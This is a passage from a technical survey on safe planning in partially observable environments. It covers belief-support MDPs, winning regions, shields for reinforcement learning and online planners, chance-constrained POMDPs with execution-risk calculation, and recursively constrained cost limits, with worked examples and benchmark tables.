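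If the agent can respond only to its latest report, any rule that eventually opens a door has a risk of at least 15%, however many reports the agent receives. This is true even if it tosses a coin to decide whether to open a door or listen again, because earlier reports play no part in the choice of door. To reduce the risk to 0.55%, the agent has to keep track of how many more reports point to one door than to the other.

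Choosing at random can make up for a lack of memory when mistakes are reversible. Kaelbling and colleagues describe an agent that is trying to get from an office to a printer and may end up in either of two places that both look like a hall, each of which requires it to go in a different direction. Any rule that always picks the same direction in a "hall" takes infinitely many steps on average, because the agent gets stuck in one of the two places. Under the best memoryless rule, the agent goes east with probability of about 0.6 and west otherwise, and it eventually gets out because a wrong turn only wastes a few steps. In the two-door example, a wrong door ends the run, so choosing at random leaves the risk at 50%.

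Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a robot crossing a grid that has a hazard and six locations, two of which look alike. If the robot always goes south in both of these, or always east in both, it has no chance of reaching the goal while avoiding the hazard. A strategy with memory goes east twice, which makes it more likely that the robot has reached the second of the two, and then goes south. The robot never observes which location it is in, but counting its moves improves its belief about where it is.

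An action can also be worth taking just for the information it provides. Arora and colleagues define the expected value of information as the average value of the agent's belief after an observation minus the value of its belief before. They prove that this is never negative, because the agent could always ignore the observation and act as it would have without it. In the two-door example, a free report at the start would raise the value from 3.8 to 5.0.

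Their own application is a drone that searches nine cells for a car. Flying to the car's cell earns 100 and each move costs 1. The drone can also climb, see all nine cells and come back down for a total cost of 2. If the drone knew where the car was, climbing would be a waste, so no optimal MDP policy includes it. When the car's location is hidden, climbing lets the drone fly straight to the car instead of spending its limited budget on a search.

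Kaelbling and colleagues note that actions generally both change the world and provide information. A robot that stops to ask for directions loses time, and a robot that drives forward may learn that a corridor is a dead end.

### When the informative action is itself dangerous

In that last example, the robot learns about the dead end by crashing into it. Similarly, opening a door in the two-door example reveals the pit's position with certainty, which no number of reports can do, but too late for the agent to avoid the pit.

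Less extreme cases are harder to judge. Suppose the agent has to lean over a crumbling edge to listen, and falls with probability 1% each time. Listening again lowers the risk at the door but could make the agent fall.

| Lead required before opening | Average number of reports if listening is harmless | Total risk if listening is harmless | Total risk if each listen is fatal with probability 1% |
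|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 15% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 2.7 | 3.0% | 5.6% |
| 3 | 4.2 | 0.55% | 4.7% |
| 4 | 5.7 | 0.10% | 5.6% |

If listening is harmless, the agent can make the risk as small as it likes by listening longer. When listening is itself dangerous, the total risk is lowest at a lead of three and rises at larger leads. Any plan that always ends by opening a door then has a risk of at least 4.7%. A user who insists on 1% would have to accept an agent that usually leaves both doors closed.

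This is consistent with the proof that information never has negative value, because the proof concerns only the observation itself. Arora and colleagues define an informative action as one that changes only the agent's belief, but leaning over the edge can also kill the agent. A planner has to weigh both effects, and one that follows a rule such as "listen whenever uncertain" considers only the information.

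### Would a better estimator or a larger penalty be enough?

Better state estimation would not prevent the MDP plan's failures, because every belief in the calculations above is already exact. Kaelbling and colleagues divide a POMDP agent into a state estimator, which updates the belief, and a policy, which chooses actions. The estimator summarises the evidence the agent has received so far, but it doesn't account for what the agent could still find out, and it doesn't control whether the agent listens. At the start of the two-door task there is no evidence, so no estimator can improve on 50%.

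Kaelbling and colleagues mention Chrisman's 1992 system, which learned a model with hidden states from experience and used it to track its belief about the current state, but chose actions without taking future uncertainty into account.

The engineer has a better case if the sensor also improves and provides readings at every step without the agent having to ask. If those readings are right 99% of the time, acting on the most likely state after one reading has a 1% risk, which may be acceptable. Many robots work under roughly these conditions, which helps explain why the shortcut is so common.

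The other reply is to raise the penalty for falling into the pit. This has no effect on an agent that acts on the most likely state, because the MDP policy avoids the pit door in both states. It doesn't help a QMDP agent either. At even odds, opening a door is worth at most 5 on average, even with no penalty for the pit. The agent values waiting at 9.0, so it prefers to wait whatever the penalty.

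A planner that works with beliefs does respond to a higher penalty. Raising the penalty from 100 to 1,000 increases the required lead from three reports to four and lowers the risk from 0.55% to 0.10%. The agent lowers the risk by collecting more reports, each as accurate as before. If the reports were right only half the time, collecting them would not help. The best policy would then be to open a door at once if the penalty was below 30, at a risk of 50%, and to wait forever if it was above 30. No penalty would make the agent both finish the task and be certain to avoid the pit.

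## Guaranteed avoidance: belief supports, winning regions and shields

In the two-door example, the sensor is sometimes wrong, so the agent cannot both finish the task and be certain of avoiding the pit. Some other problems allow both, even though the state is hidden. A planner can determine whether a given problem does if it knows which events are possible, even without their probabilities.

### Why the probabilities drop out

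Suppose the agent follows a fixed policy that chooses each action from the history of actions and observations. If the agent holds belief b, its risk is the average of the risks from the states it might be in:

Pr_b(fatal) = Σ_s b(s) Pr_s(fatal).

No term in the sum is negative, so the risk is zero only if Pr_s(fatal) = 0 for every state s with b(s) > 0. The probability of reaching the goal is an average over the same states, so it equals one only if it is one from each of them. Whether the policy wins therefore depends only on the belief support, the set of states with probability above zero. In the two-door example, the belief is 50/50 at the start and 99.45/0.55 after three agreeing reports. Both beliefs have the same support, so a policy that won from one would also win from the other.

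The exact transition probabilities also don't affect whether the agent eventually reaches the goal. Suppose there are finitely many supports, the policy depends only on the current one, and some path to the goal remains open from every situation the agent can get into. The agent then gets repeated chances to follow such a path, and the probability that it misses all of them shrinks to zero. This holds even if a path has only a 1% chance of success, although reaching the goal takes longer on average than with a 90% chance.

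### The belief-support MDP

The planner can therefore track the support instead of the belief. If the agent has support B, takes action a and receives observation o, its new support is

B′ = { s′ : T(s, a, s′) > 0 for some s in B, and O(s′, a, o) > 0 }.

This is the belief update with each sum replaced by a check of whether the state is possible. It keeps every state the action could have led to, then removes those that could not have produced the observation.

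The support update is coarser than Bayes' rule. In the four-cell corridor from the first section, the agent starts with support {1, 2, 4}. After moving east it could be in any of the four cells, and not seeing the goal rules out cell 3, which leaves {1, 2, 4} again. A second move gives the same set, although by then Bayes' rule gives cell 4 a probability of 74%.

The supports become the states of a new, fully observable model called the belief-support MDP. Its actions are those of the POMDP, and taking an action in support B can lead to any support that a possible observation would produce. A support counts as fatal if it contains at least one fatal state, and as a goal only if all its states are goals. The POMDP's finite state set has finitely many subsets, so this model is finite, whereas the belief MDP is infinite.

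For the two-door example, the whole model fits in a small table. "Left" and "right" give the position of the pit.

| Support | Open the left door | Open the right door | Wait | Listen, perfect sensor | Listen, 85% sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {left} | Fatal | Goal | {left} | {left} | {left} |
| {right} | Goal | Fatal | {right} | {right} | {right} |
| {left, right} | Goal or fatal | Goal or fatal | {left, right} | {left} or {right} | {left, right} |

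With a perfect sensor, the agent moves from the bottom row to one of the others after one report. With the 85% sensor, either report is possible wherever the pit is, so the agent stays in the bottom row until it opens a door.

### Winning regions and doing nothing

A winning region is a set of winning belief supports. The maximal winning region contains every winning support. In the two-door example, it always includes {left} and {right}, but it includes {left, right} only if the sensor is perfect.

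Each support may have its own winning policy. The agent always knows its current support, so it can switch to a policy that wins from there. It cannot choose a separate policy for each hidden state in this way, because it cannot tell which state it is in.

*Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, by Junges, Jansen and Seshia, distinguishes two properties that a set of supports can have:

- **Deadlock-free:** from every support in the set, some action keeps the agent in the set whatever happens.
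- **Productive:** from every support in the set, some finite path leads to the goal, and no action along it could take the agent out of the set.

A productive set is always deadlock-free, but the reverse is not true. With the 85% sensor, the set that contains only {left, right} is deadlock-free because the agent can wait there forever. It is not productive because every path to the goal goes through a door that may be fatal. The specification includes the goal because waiting forever would be enough if the task were only to avoid the pit.

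### How hard the problem is

If n states look alike, the agent's support may be any of their 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets. Computing the winning region takes time polynomial in the size of the belief-support MDP, but that MDP can be exponentially larger than the POMDP. Deciding whether a belief is winning is EXPTIME-complete, so it can be done in exponential time, but no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. This is still much easier than maximising reward in a POMDP, which is undecidable.

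A winning policy may also need exponential memory. The right action can depend on the support, so in the worst case the agent has to remember which of exponentially many supports it is in.

The number of states is a poor guide to the number of belief supports. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* includes a maze with 65 states and only four observations among its test problems, and another problem with 13,021 states and 8,584 observations. Both have about 3 × 10¹⁷ belief supports, because far more states look alike in the maze.

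### Searching for simple policies first

Many problems have winning policies that are much simpler than those needed in the worst case. The method of Junges, Jansen and Seshia searches for these simpler policies and combines them, without building the belief-support MDP.

It starts from an encoding by Chatterjee, Chmelik and Davies, which describes a memoryless policy, one that reacts only to the current observation, as a problem in propositional logic. The encoding uses three kinds of true-or-false variable:

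- for each observation and action, whether the policy ever takes that action on that observation;
- for each state, whether the agent can get there under the policy;
- for each state and each number j, whether the agent could get from there to the goal within j steps.

A solver then searches for values that meet four conditions. The policy must have at least one action for every observation. The reachable states must include the whole starting support and every state the chosen actions can lead to. No fatal state may be reachable. Every reachable state must have a path to the goal of at most k steps. Without the last condition, the solver could return a policy that loops forever without reaching the goal.

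Finding a memoryless winning policy is NP-complete, but modern solvers often handle such problems well. However, a memoryless winning policy may not exist, as the following maze shows. The agent observes only which directions have a neighbouring cell. Cells 6, 7 and 8 look the same because each has neighbours to the north and south.

| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | | 7 | | 8 |
| 9 (fatal) | | 10 (goal) | | 11 (fatal) |

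If the agent starts in cell 1 or cell 5, a memoryless policy is enough. The agent walks along the top row, turns south at cell 3 and goes south again at cell 7. Cells 2 and 4 look alike, so the agent picks east or west at random there and eventually reaches cell 3.

If the agent might be in cell 6 or cell 8, it has to go north first, because going south would be fatal. But a memoryless policy that goes north in cells 6 and 8 must also go north in cell 7, so the agent can never reach the goal.

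The method works around this by adding shortcuts. Once the solver has found the policy for cells 1 and 5, the method adds an action to the model that means "follow that policy from here on". This action leads straight to the goal from every state where the old policy wins, and to a fatal state from everywhere else. For cells 6 and 8, the solver can now return "go north, then take the shortcut". In the original maze, an agent following this policy goes north in the first cell of this kind and south in the next. This behaviour requires memory, although the solver searched only for a memoryless policy in the extended model.

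The full procedure repeats this step:

1. Begin with a region that contains only goal states.
2. Ask the solver for a policy that wins from at least one support outside the region.
3. Add the newly covered supports to the region, and make the policy available as a shortcut.
4. Go back to step 2, and stop when the solver finds nothing new.

Shortcuts never change which supports are winning, so they introduce no false guarantees. The region is productive after every round, so a user can stop early and still have a valid, if smaller, region. Every non-empty subset of a winning support is also winning, so the program needs to store only the largest sets, which take little space. The final version also removes the limit k. Instead, it gives each state a number and requires that from every reachable state some move leads to a state with a lower number.

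The tests ran on one laptop core with a 15-minute limit. They used six kinds of grid problem, each in two sizes.

| Problem | States | Belief supports | Time to a winning policy from the start | Time until the region stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks, 6 × 6 grid | 816 | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | 226 s | 753 s |
| Refuel, 6 × 6 grid | 270 | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ | 2 s | 6 s |
| Evade, 7 × 7 grid | 8,108 | 4.4 × 10¹¹ | 576 s | 613 s |
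| Avoid, 7 × 7 grid | 13,021 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 40 s | 745 s |
| Intercept, 7 × 7 grid | 4,705 | 6.4 × 10¹⁰ | 11 s | 116 s |
| Obstacle, 8 × 8 grid | 65 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | under 1 s | 30 s |

The method solved all 12 cases. The original encoding requires the user to choose the amount of memory and the limit k in advance. It solved four cases with one fixed choice for all problems and 11 with the best choice for each problem. Even with the best choice, it took 195 seconds on the larger Obstacle maze, while the new method took less than one second.

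The new method's weakness is that it can stop before finding the maximal region. A small problem might need a policy that no chain of shortcuts produces, and the method would then wrongly treat a winning support as losing, which is a conservative error. The paper reports that its regions were maximal on the benchmarks, but the evidence is thin because the exact method, which analyses the whole belief-support MDP, finished on only three of the 12 cases.

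### From a region to a shield

A winning region can supply a safe policy and also filter the actions of any other policy. For each support B in the region W, a shield allows only actions that keep the next support in W, whatever the agent observes. The agent can choose among the allowed actions by any method, including one that does not account for safety.

An agent that obeys the shield never enters a fatal state, but it might never reach the goal, because it can keep choosing allowed actions that make no progress. For example, with a perfect sensor, the two-door shield lets the agent wait any number of times.

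The theorem in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* therefore adds a fairness condition. A policy is fair if, in every support it visits infinitely often, it takes every allowed action infinitely often. Any fair policy that obeys the shield of a productive region reaches the goal with probability one and reaches a fatal state with probability zero.

The proof relies on the number of supports being finite, so every endless run eventually settles into a group of supports that it keeps revisiting. Since the region is productive, a path of allowed actions leads from each of these supports to a goal. A fair agent keeps trying all of the allowed actions, so it eventually follows such a path to the end. The group must therefore contain a goal.

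A policy that gives every allowed action some probability is fair, so most learning agents are fair while they explore. A trained agent that has settled on one action per situation may not be. The theorem also sets no limit on how long the agent takes to reach the goal. If a user cares only about avoidance, a deadlock-free region is enough, even if the policy is not fair.

### Learning behind a shield

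Reinforcement learning agents learn by trial and error, so without protection they discover fatal states by entering them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) tested how much a shield helps. Computing the shield with the method above took between 2 and 167 seconds per problem.

They used the same six kinds of grid problem:

- **Rocks:** collect a valuable rock and deliver it, without picking up a dangerous one.
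- **Refuel:** cross the grid without hitting an obstacle or running out of fuel, with noisy readings of position and fuel level.
- **Evade:** reach a door before a faster robot catches the agent. The agent sees only nearby cells, but can scan the whole grid instead of moving.
- **Avoid:** reach the opposite corner while keeping away from patrols that move at uncertain speeds.
- **Intercept:** catch another robot before it leaves through one of two exits.
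- **Obstacle:** find the exit of a maze with fixed traps, starting from an uncertain position and moving an uncertain distance at each step.

The experiments used five learning algorithms: DQN, DDQN, PPO, a discrete version of SAC, and REINFORCE. The main results are for REINFORCE, which updates its policy after each complete run. It trained for 5,000 runs per problem, and each run could contain at most one violation. The table gives averages over the six problems.

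| Setting | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield faded out gradually | 27 | 5 |

The zeros follow from the theorem, so they mainly confirm that the software works. The first row is more informative because it shows that, without a shield, the agent violated the safety rule in 63% of its training runs and continued to violate it after training.

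In the last two rows, the agent trained with the shield for the first 1,000 runs. When the shield was switched off suddenly, the agent had never experienced the consequences of a forbidden action and had relied on the shield to rule such actions out. In the gradual version, the shield was active at each step with a probability that fell slowly from one to zero. The agent met occasional penalties while it was still mostly protected, and it learned to imitate the shield. This removed more than 99% of the violations, but 27 remained, and there is no guarantee once the shield is off. Carr and colleagues suggest fading out a shield where a violation would be unfortunate but not critical.

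They also tested giving the agent the belief support as an extra input while leaving it free to choose its actions. This state estimator speeds up learning, because the agent no longer has to work out what its history implies, but it does not make the agent safe. In one position in the Obstacle maze, an unshielded agent that knew its support estimated the value of going south at 784 and west at 733. South was better from most of the places it might have been in, so it went south and hit a trap.

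An unshielded agent did worse than a shielded agent that received only the observation, even when the unshielded agent also received the belief support and the list of actions the shield would allow. Blocking unsafe actions therefore appears to help a learner more than telling it which actions are safe.

Shields also helped agents learn to complete the task. In the Obstacle maze, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield but reached the exit after about 47 with one, so the shielded learner saw the reward from the beginning. In Avoid, unshielded agents learned to stay in a corner that the patrols could not reach instead of completing the task. They scored about −100, while the best possible score was 991.

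The benefit varied, however. In Evade, a random agent reached the door in 1% of runs without a shield and in 8% with one, so the reward remained rare. The shield seldom blocked an action, and the collisions it prevented were so improbable that average rewards hardly changed. It did sometimes leave scanning as the best remaining option, and scanning shrinks the support, which allows more actions.

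In Refuel, the shield reduced performance when runs ended after about 13 steps. The rover has to rely on a lucky move to reach the goal before its fuel runs out, and the shield sends it back to recharge whenever bad luck could strand it, so it may need several attempts. Unshielded agents took the risk and often reached the goal. With longer runs, the difference disappeared.

### Shields for planners that think as they go

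A shield can also protect a planner that already has a model. Large POMDPs usually need online planning, in which the agent chooses only its next action, takes it, and plans again from the new belief. POMCP, the best-known online planning algorithm, represents the belief as a collection of sampled states, called particles, and simulates many possible futures from them. It maximises average reward but does not guarantee safety.

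*Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023) adds winning regions to POMCP in two ways. Prior pruning removes forbidden actions before the simulations start, but only for the next move. On-the-fly backtracking checks every action inside the simulations as well.

Both versions avoided all unsafe states in the tests, but their rewards differed greatly. In a Refuel problem on a 9 × 9 grid, with results averaged over ten runs, POMCP without a shield scored 742 and entered unsafe states 40 times per run. With prior pruning it scored −262, and with backtracking 905. Under prior pruning, the simulated futures still include routes that the shield will block later, so the planner heads for a reward it cannot collect, much as a QMDP agent relies on information it will not receive.

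The guarantee also has a gap, as Sheng and colleagues acknowledge, because a support must contain every possible state and a sample of particles may miss improbable ones. In the two-door example with the 85% sensor and a lead of six reports, the probability that the pit is behind the door thought safe is about 0.003%. A fresh sample of 10,000 particles would miss this case 74% of the time, and a shield that used only the particles would then let the agent open the door. The risk is tiny but not zero, so the guarantee does not hold. Updating the support directly from the possible transitions, as Carr and colleagues do, avoids the problem.

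### Splitting large problems into parts

Computing the region remains the bottleneck. On a Refuel problem with only 1,081 states, the method ran for an hour without finishing. Sheng and colleagues therefore divide the model into smaller ones, such as the rooms of a building, and work backwards from the room that contains the goal. They compute the region for that room first, then use its safe entrances as the goals for each neighbouring room, and repeat until nothing changes.

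The combined region is productive for the whole problem. The approach scaled to a version of Rocks with 1.2 million states, where the best shielded planner scored 540 and stayed safe, while the unshielded one scored 1,008 but had about two unsafe events per run.

Some of that loss may come from the division, because the combined region can be smaller than the true one. In one example, a robot sometimes slips and moves two cells instead of one. From one cell, its only safe plan is to go back and forth between two rooms until a slip carries it past the danger. Neither room's model contains the whole plan, so the method classifies the cell as losing.

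Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, build a complete shield for each part and let the agent take only actions that every local shield allows. They prove that this keeps the agent from ever entering a fatal state.

| Problem | States | One shield for the whole problem | Local shields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 6 × 6 grid | 37 | 1 s | 2 s |
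| Obstacle, 10 × 10 grid | 101 | 598 s | 55 s |
| Obstacle, 20 × 20 grid | 401 | Timed out | 1,605 s |
| Refuel, 16 × 16 grid | 4,609 | Timed out | 860 s |
| Intercept, 16 × 16 grid | 49,235 | Timed out | 4,601 s |

The paper claims to handle environments two orders of magnitude larger than earlier methods could, but its state counts support a smaller gain. The largest problem it solved has 1.6 times as many states as the largest that earlier methods solved for Obstacle, 3.8 times as many for Refuel and 5.1 times as many for Intercept.

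Local shields also made learning somewhat slower. During training, 75% of runs with local shields reached the goal, compared with 90% with a single shield and 25% with none. After training, 95% of runs reached the goal with either kind of shield.

The proof covers only avoidance. An agent that doesn't know which part of the problem it is in can stay safe but get stuck, for the same reason as in the two-door example. If the only safe action in one room is to go north and the only safe action in another is to go south, an agent that might be in either has no action that both shields allow. The user also has to divide the problem by hand.

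*Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) addresses the case of several agents that each see only part of the situation.

### Sensors that can be wrong

Faster algorithms do not help in the two-door example, where the belief-support MDP has only a handful of states and no policy wins. A more accurate sensor doesn't help either, unless it never gives a false report. The table compares sensors that give false reports with sensors that sometimes give a blank report instead.

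| Each report is | Can the agent win from the start? | Average number of requests | Risk on opening a door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct 85% of the time, otherwise wrong | No | 4.2, for a lead of three | 0.55% |
| Correct 99.99% of the time, otherwise wrong | No | 1 | 0.01% |
| Correct 85% of the time, otherwise blank | Yes | 1.2 | 0 |
| Correct 1% of the time, otherwise blank | Yes | 100 | 0 |
| Always correct | Yes | 1 | 0 |

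If a sensor is blank 99% of the time but never wrong, the agent can keep reading it until it gets a report. The sensor could stay blank forever, but the probability of this is zero, so the policy still reaches the goal with probability one. By the standard of reaching the goal with probability one, this sensor is better than one that is wrong once in 10,000 reports.

That ranking ignores penalties. With a penalty of 1 per request and a discount of 0.95, querying the mostly blank sensor until it returns a reading is worth about −15, while waiting forever is worth −10. A shielded agent that maximised its score would therefore wait forever and never open a door. This would obey the shield but violate the fairness condition.

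The benchmark problems have winning policies because their sensors are mostly incomplete rather than wrong. In Rocks, the agent can find out for certain whether a rock is dangerous by sampling it from an adjacent cell. In Obstacle, it always sees correctly whether it is on a trap or at the exit. Good results on these problems are therefore weak evidence about how a method would perform on a robot whose camera sometimes gives false readings.

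Scarbro and Mangal (2026) tested that case in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*. In one of their four problems, TaxiNet, an aircraft has to follow the centre line of a runway while a neural network estimates its position from camera images. The network makes mistakes, and each possible mistake keeps more positions in the support. They compared several shields and concluded that the support-based shield is sound but may be too conservative to be usable. Their own shield keeps the error probabilities, as ranges estimated from labelled data, and allows an action if it is safe with at least a chosen probability, so it accepts some risk.

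## Bounding the probability of a fatal state

A planner that accepts some risk needs a way to calculate how much risk a plan carries, and under partial observability the plan branches with every observation. The standard model is the chance-constrained POMDP. It adds a set Φ of fatal states and a limit Δ, called the chance constraint, on the probability of ever entering one. The planner then solves

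maximise V_π(b₀) subject to er_π(b₀) ≤ Δ,

where b₀ is the starting belief and er_π(b₀) is the execution risk, the probability that policy π leads to a fatal state from there. This is Geibel's problem with a belief in place of the state, so the two-door example no longer needs the −100 for the pit. *ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024) adds that aviation and finance often state their requirements as a target failure probability already.

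### Calculating execution risk

*RAO* (Rodrigues Quemel e Assis Santana, Thiébaux and Williams, 2016) systematically derives execution risk for POMDPs. Suppose the agent holds belief b, which may already assign some probability to fatal states, and the plan's next action is a. The calculation has four steps.

1. Add up the probability that the agent is already in a fatal state: r(b) = Σ_{s∈Φ} b(s).
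2. Predict the next state from the surviving states only, rescaled so that they sum to one: b̄(s′) = Σ_{s∉Φ} T(s, a, s′) b(s) / (1 − r(b)).
3. For each observation o, compute its probability Pr(o | b̄) = Σ_s′ O(s′, a, o) b̄(s′), and correct b̄ by Bayes' rule to get the next belief b_o.
4. Combine the results:

er(b) = r(b) + (1 − r(b)) Σ_o Pr(o | b̄) er(b_o).

The first term is the probability that the agent is dead now, and the second is the probability that it is alive now and dies later. At the end of the plan the second term is zero, so er(b) = r(b), and the planner works backwards from there to compute er for earlier steps.

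Unlike the ordinary belief update, the second step first removes the fatal states. Khonji, Jasour and Williams (2019) explain why in *Approximability of Constant-horizon Constrained POMDP*. A fatal state would have prevented the agent from taking its next action, so if the agent has reached a given point in the plan, none of its earlier states can have been fatal, even if no sensor reports this.

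### What survival does and does not show

Suppose an area contains a hidden hazard with probability 0.5. If the hazard is there, it kills the agent with probability 0.2 at each step. The agent plans to spend five steps in the area, and its sensors give no information about the hazard.

| Steps survived | Probability that the hazard is there | Risk of the next step | Execution risk of the rest of the plan |
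|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 10.0% | 33.6% |
| 1 | 44.4% | 8.9% | 26.2% |
| 2 | 39.0% | 7.8% | 19.0% |
| 3 | 33.9% | 6.8% | 12.2% |
| 4 | 29.1% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 24.7% | | 0 |

The recursion computes the execution risk in each row from the risk in the next. At the start, it is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.262 = 0.336. A direct calculation gives the same answer: the hazard is present with probability 0.5 and, if present, kills within five steps with probability 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.672, so the risk is 0.5 × 0.672 = 0.336.

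A planner that does not condition on survival would overestimate the risk here, so it might reject a plan that meets the limit. If it kept the probability of the hazard at 50% throughout, it would calculate a risk of 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If it kept fatal states in the belief and still applied the fourth step, it would count the same deaths several times and calculate a risk of 74%.

An agent that survives all five steps assigns a probability of 24.7% to the hazard being there. That is the correct belief for its next decision, but it doesn't show that the plan was safe, because it leaves out the agents that died. Out of 1,000 agents that follow the plan, about 500 enter an area with a hazard, and 336 of them die. Of the 664 survivors, 164 were exposed to the hazard, and 164/664 is 24.7%.

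A deadlier hazard makes the survivors more confident that there is no hazard. If it killed with probability 0.9 at each step, almost exactly half of the agents would die, but the survivors would assign the hazard a probability of 0.001%. Comparing the two plans by the survivors' beliefs would therefore favor the more dangerous one.

The limit therefore has to apply to the risk calculated before the plan starts. As with a repeated gamble, a limit of 10% on each step would allow the whole plan, despite its total risk of 33.6%. Replanning creates the same problem if the limit resets with each new plan. After surviving five steps, the agent could plan another five at a risk of 16.6%, less than half the risk of the first plan. But the risk of all ten steps, calculated from the start, is 44.6%.

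### RAO*: searching with a risk allowance

To keep the total within the limit, a planner can treat Δ as an allowance and reduce it along the way. If the agent starts a step with allowance Δ and the step kills it with probability r, survivors may take an average risk of at most

Δ′ = (Δ − r) / (1 − r)

in the rest of the plan. With a limit of 20% in the hazard example, the first step reduces the allowance to 11.1% and the second to 2.4%. The third step has a risk of 7.8%, so the agent has to leave after two steps.

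When a step can produce several observations, the planner divides the allowance among the branches, just as Hamel-De le Court and colleagues divide a risk budget among observed states.

RAO* is a search algorithm for problems with a fixed number of steps. It builds a tree of the beliefs that the agent could reach and expands only the parts that look useful. It needs two heuristics, which are quick estimates for beliefs it has not yet explored. The estimate of future reward must never be too low, and the estimate of future risk must never be too high. The search then repeats these steps:

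1. Take the plan that currently looks best and choose one of its unexplored beliefs.
2. Work out which beliefs each action could lead to from there, and apply the two heuristics to them.
3. Discard every action whose estimated risk exceeds the allowance. The true risk is at least as high as the estimate, so no continuation could make that action acceptable.
4. Pass the new estimates back towards the start, and choose the best remaining action at each belief.

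The search ends when the best plan has no unexplored beliefs. That plan's reward is then exact, and the estimates for the alternatives are optimistic, so none can be better. In the hazard example with a 20% limit, the search discards the third step without examining the fourth or fifth. Rodrigues Quemel e Assis Santana and colleagues demonstrated the algorithm on two practical problems, restoring a power supply and controlling an autonomous science agent.

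The optimistic risk estimate makes it dangerous to stop the search early. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a risk limit of 2/3. If the search stops before exploring one particular state, it counts the risk from that state as zero, so the best plan appears to have a risk of 1/4 when its actual risk is 3/4. An agent with a deadline for each decision could easily stop too early in this way.

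Their own algorithm, RAMCP, limits a slightly different quantity, the probability that the total payoff falls below some threshold. It starts with an estimate of 1 and lowers it only as its simulations find histories that end above the threshold. If it runs out of time, the estimate is therefore too pessimistic rather than too optimistic.

### Why sharing a limit makes planning harder

Planning a fixed number of steps ahead takes polynomial time when there is no risk limit, because the planner can find the best action for each possible history separately. A risk limit prevents this because the risk the planner accepts in one branch reduces what it can accept in the others.

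Khonji and colleagues prove that planning with a risk limit Δ is NP-hard even if the plan has only two steps and the agent sees the state. Their proof uses the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits a weight limit. In the planning problem, the first step takes the agent to one of many situations, each of which offers a reward at some risk, and the planner has to decide in which situations to accept the risk. The rewards correspond to the items' values, the risks to their weights, and Δ to the knapsack's capacity.

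They also give an approximation method that, for any chosen error ε, finds a plan that stays within the limit and earns at least 1 − ε times the best possible reward. Its running time is polynomial for a fixed number of steps but depends on the number of possible sequences of actions and observations. With four actions and two observations, there are about 600 million sequences over ten steps.

A plan may also have to end early because it has used up its allowance. Khonji and colleagues accept such plans if the agent can stop safely, as an underwater glider can by floating to the surface at any time. They note that RAO* can report that no plan exists even when a full-length plan does exist.

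### Limits on expected cost

An older model, the constrained POMDP, limits an expected total cost instead of a probability. It suits resources such as fuel or time, where every unit used matters. It is a looser safety measure because a limit of 5 on expected damage allows both a certain loss of 5 and a 5% chance of losing 100. Khonji and colleagues show in detail that a chance constraint is a special case of a cost constraint. This is because risk can be written as an expected cost, as in Geibel and Wysotzki's method.

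*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) shows that such limits can permit reckless behaviour in some branches. In its example, a rover has to leave a cave through tunnel A or tunnel B, and its expected wheel damage must not exceed 5. The rover can take B immediately, or go to A first, see whether the ground looks rocky, and then choose a tunnel.

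| Choice | Reward | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| Take B immediately | 10 | 5 |
| Inspect A, see rocks, take A | 12 | 8 |
| Inspect A, see rocks, take B | 0 | 5 |
| Inspect A, see no rocks, take A | 12 | 2 |

Rocks are visible half the time. A rover that always takes A has an average damage of 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5, which meets the limit, and its reward of 12 is the highest available. The optimal plan therefore sends the rover into A even when it has just seen rocks there. Its expected damage is then 8, though it could still choose B and stay within the limit. The plan meets the limit on average because the low damage when no rocks are visible offsets the high damage when they are. Ho and colleagues call this behavior stochastic self-destruction.

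Replanning doesn't fix the plan, because the rover later overrules a decision that the plan depended on. A rover that sees the rocks and solves the problem again with a limit of 5 will choose B, but by then it has lost the reward for taking B at the start. A rover that replans this way earns 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 0 = 6 on average, compared with 10 for going to B directly.

### Recursive constraints

The remedy that Ho and colleagues propose is to apply the limit after every possible history as well as at the start. At each point, the expected cost incurred so far plus the expected cost of the rest of the plan must stay within the original limit. They write the allowance as d, which starts at the limit and changes with each action:

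d_next = (d − C(b, a)) / γ,

where C(b, a) is the expected cost of the action and γ is the discount. The expected cost of the remaining plan may never exceed d.

In the cave, inspecting A uses none of the rover's allowance, so it still has 5 left when it sees the rocks. Taking A would use 8, so the constraint forbids it. The planner calculates in advance that inspecting A is worth only 6 under this rule, so it sends the rover to B immediately. Ho and colleagues prove that, if any plan meets the recursive constraints, some optimal plan needs no randomness. An optimal plan also remains optimal when the agent reconsiders it later, which was not true of the plan in the cave.

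The experiments compare the proposed algorithm, ARCS, with CGCP, a method that finds near-optimal plans under an ordinary cost limit. A run is overspent if the allowance d becomes negative.

| Problem | CGCP: overspent runs | CGCP: reward | ARCS: overspent runs | ARCS: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave example | 51% | 12.0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| Larger tunnel problem | 50% | 1.6 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Tiger problem with a cost limit | 75% | −1.7 | 0 | −5.8 |
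| Rock sampling, medium | 41% | 12.0 | 0 | 11.8 |
| Rock sampling, large | 36% | 10.8 | 0 | 6.6 |

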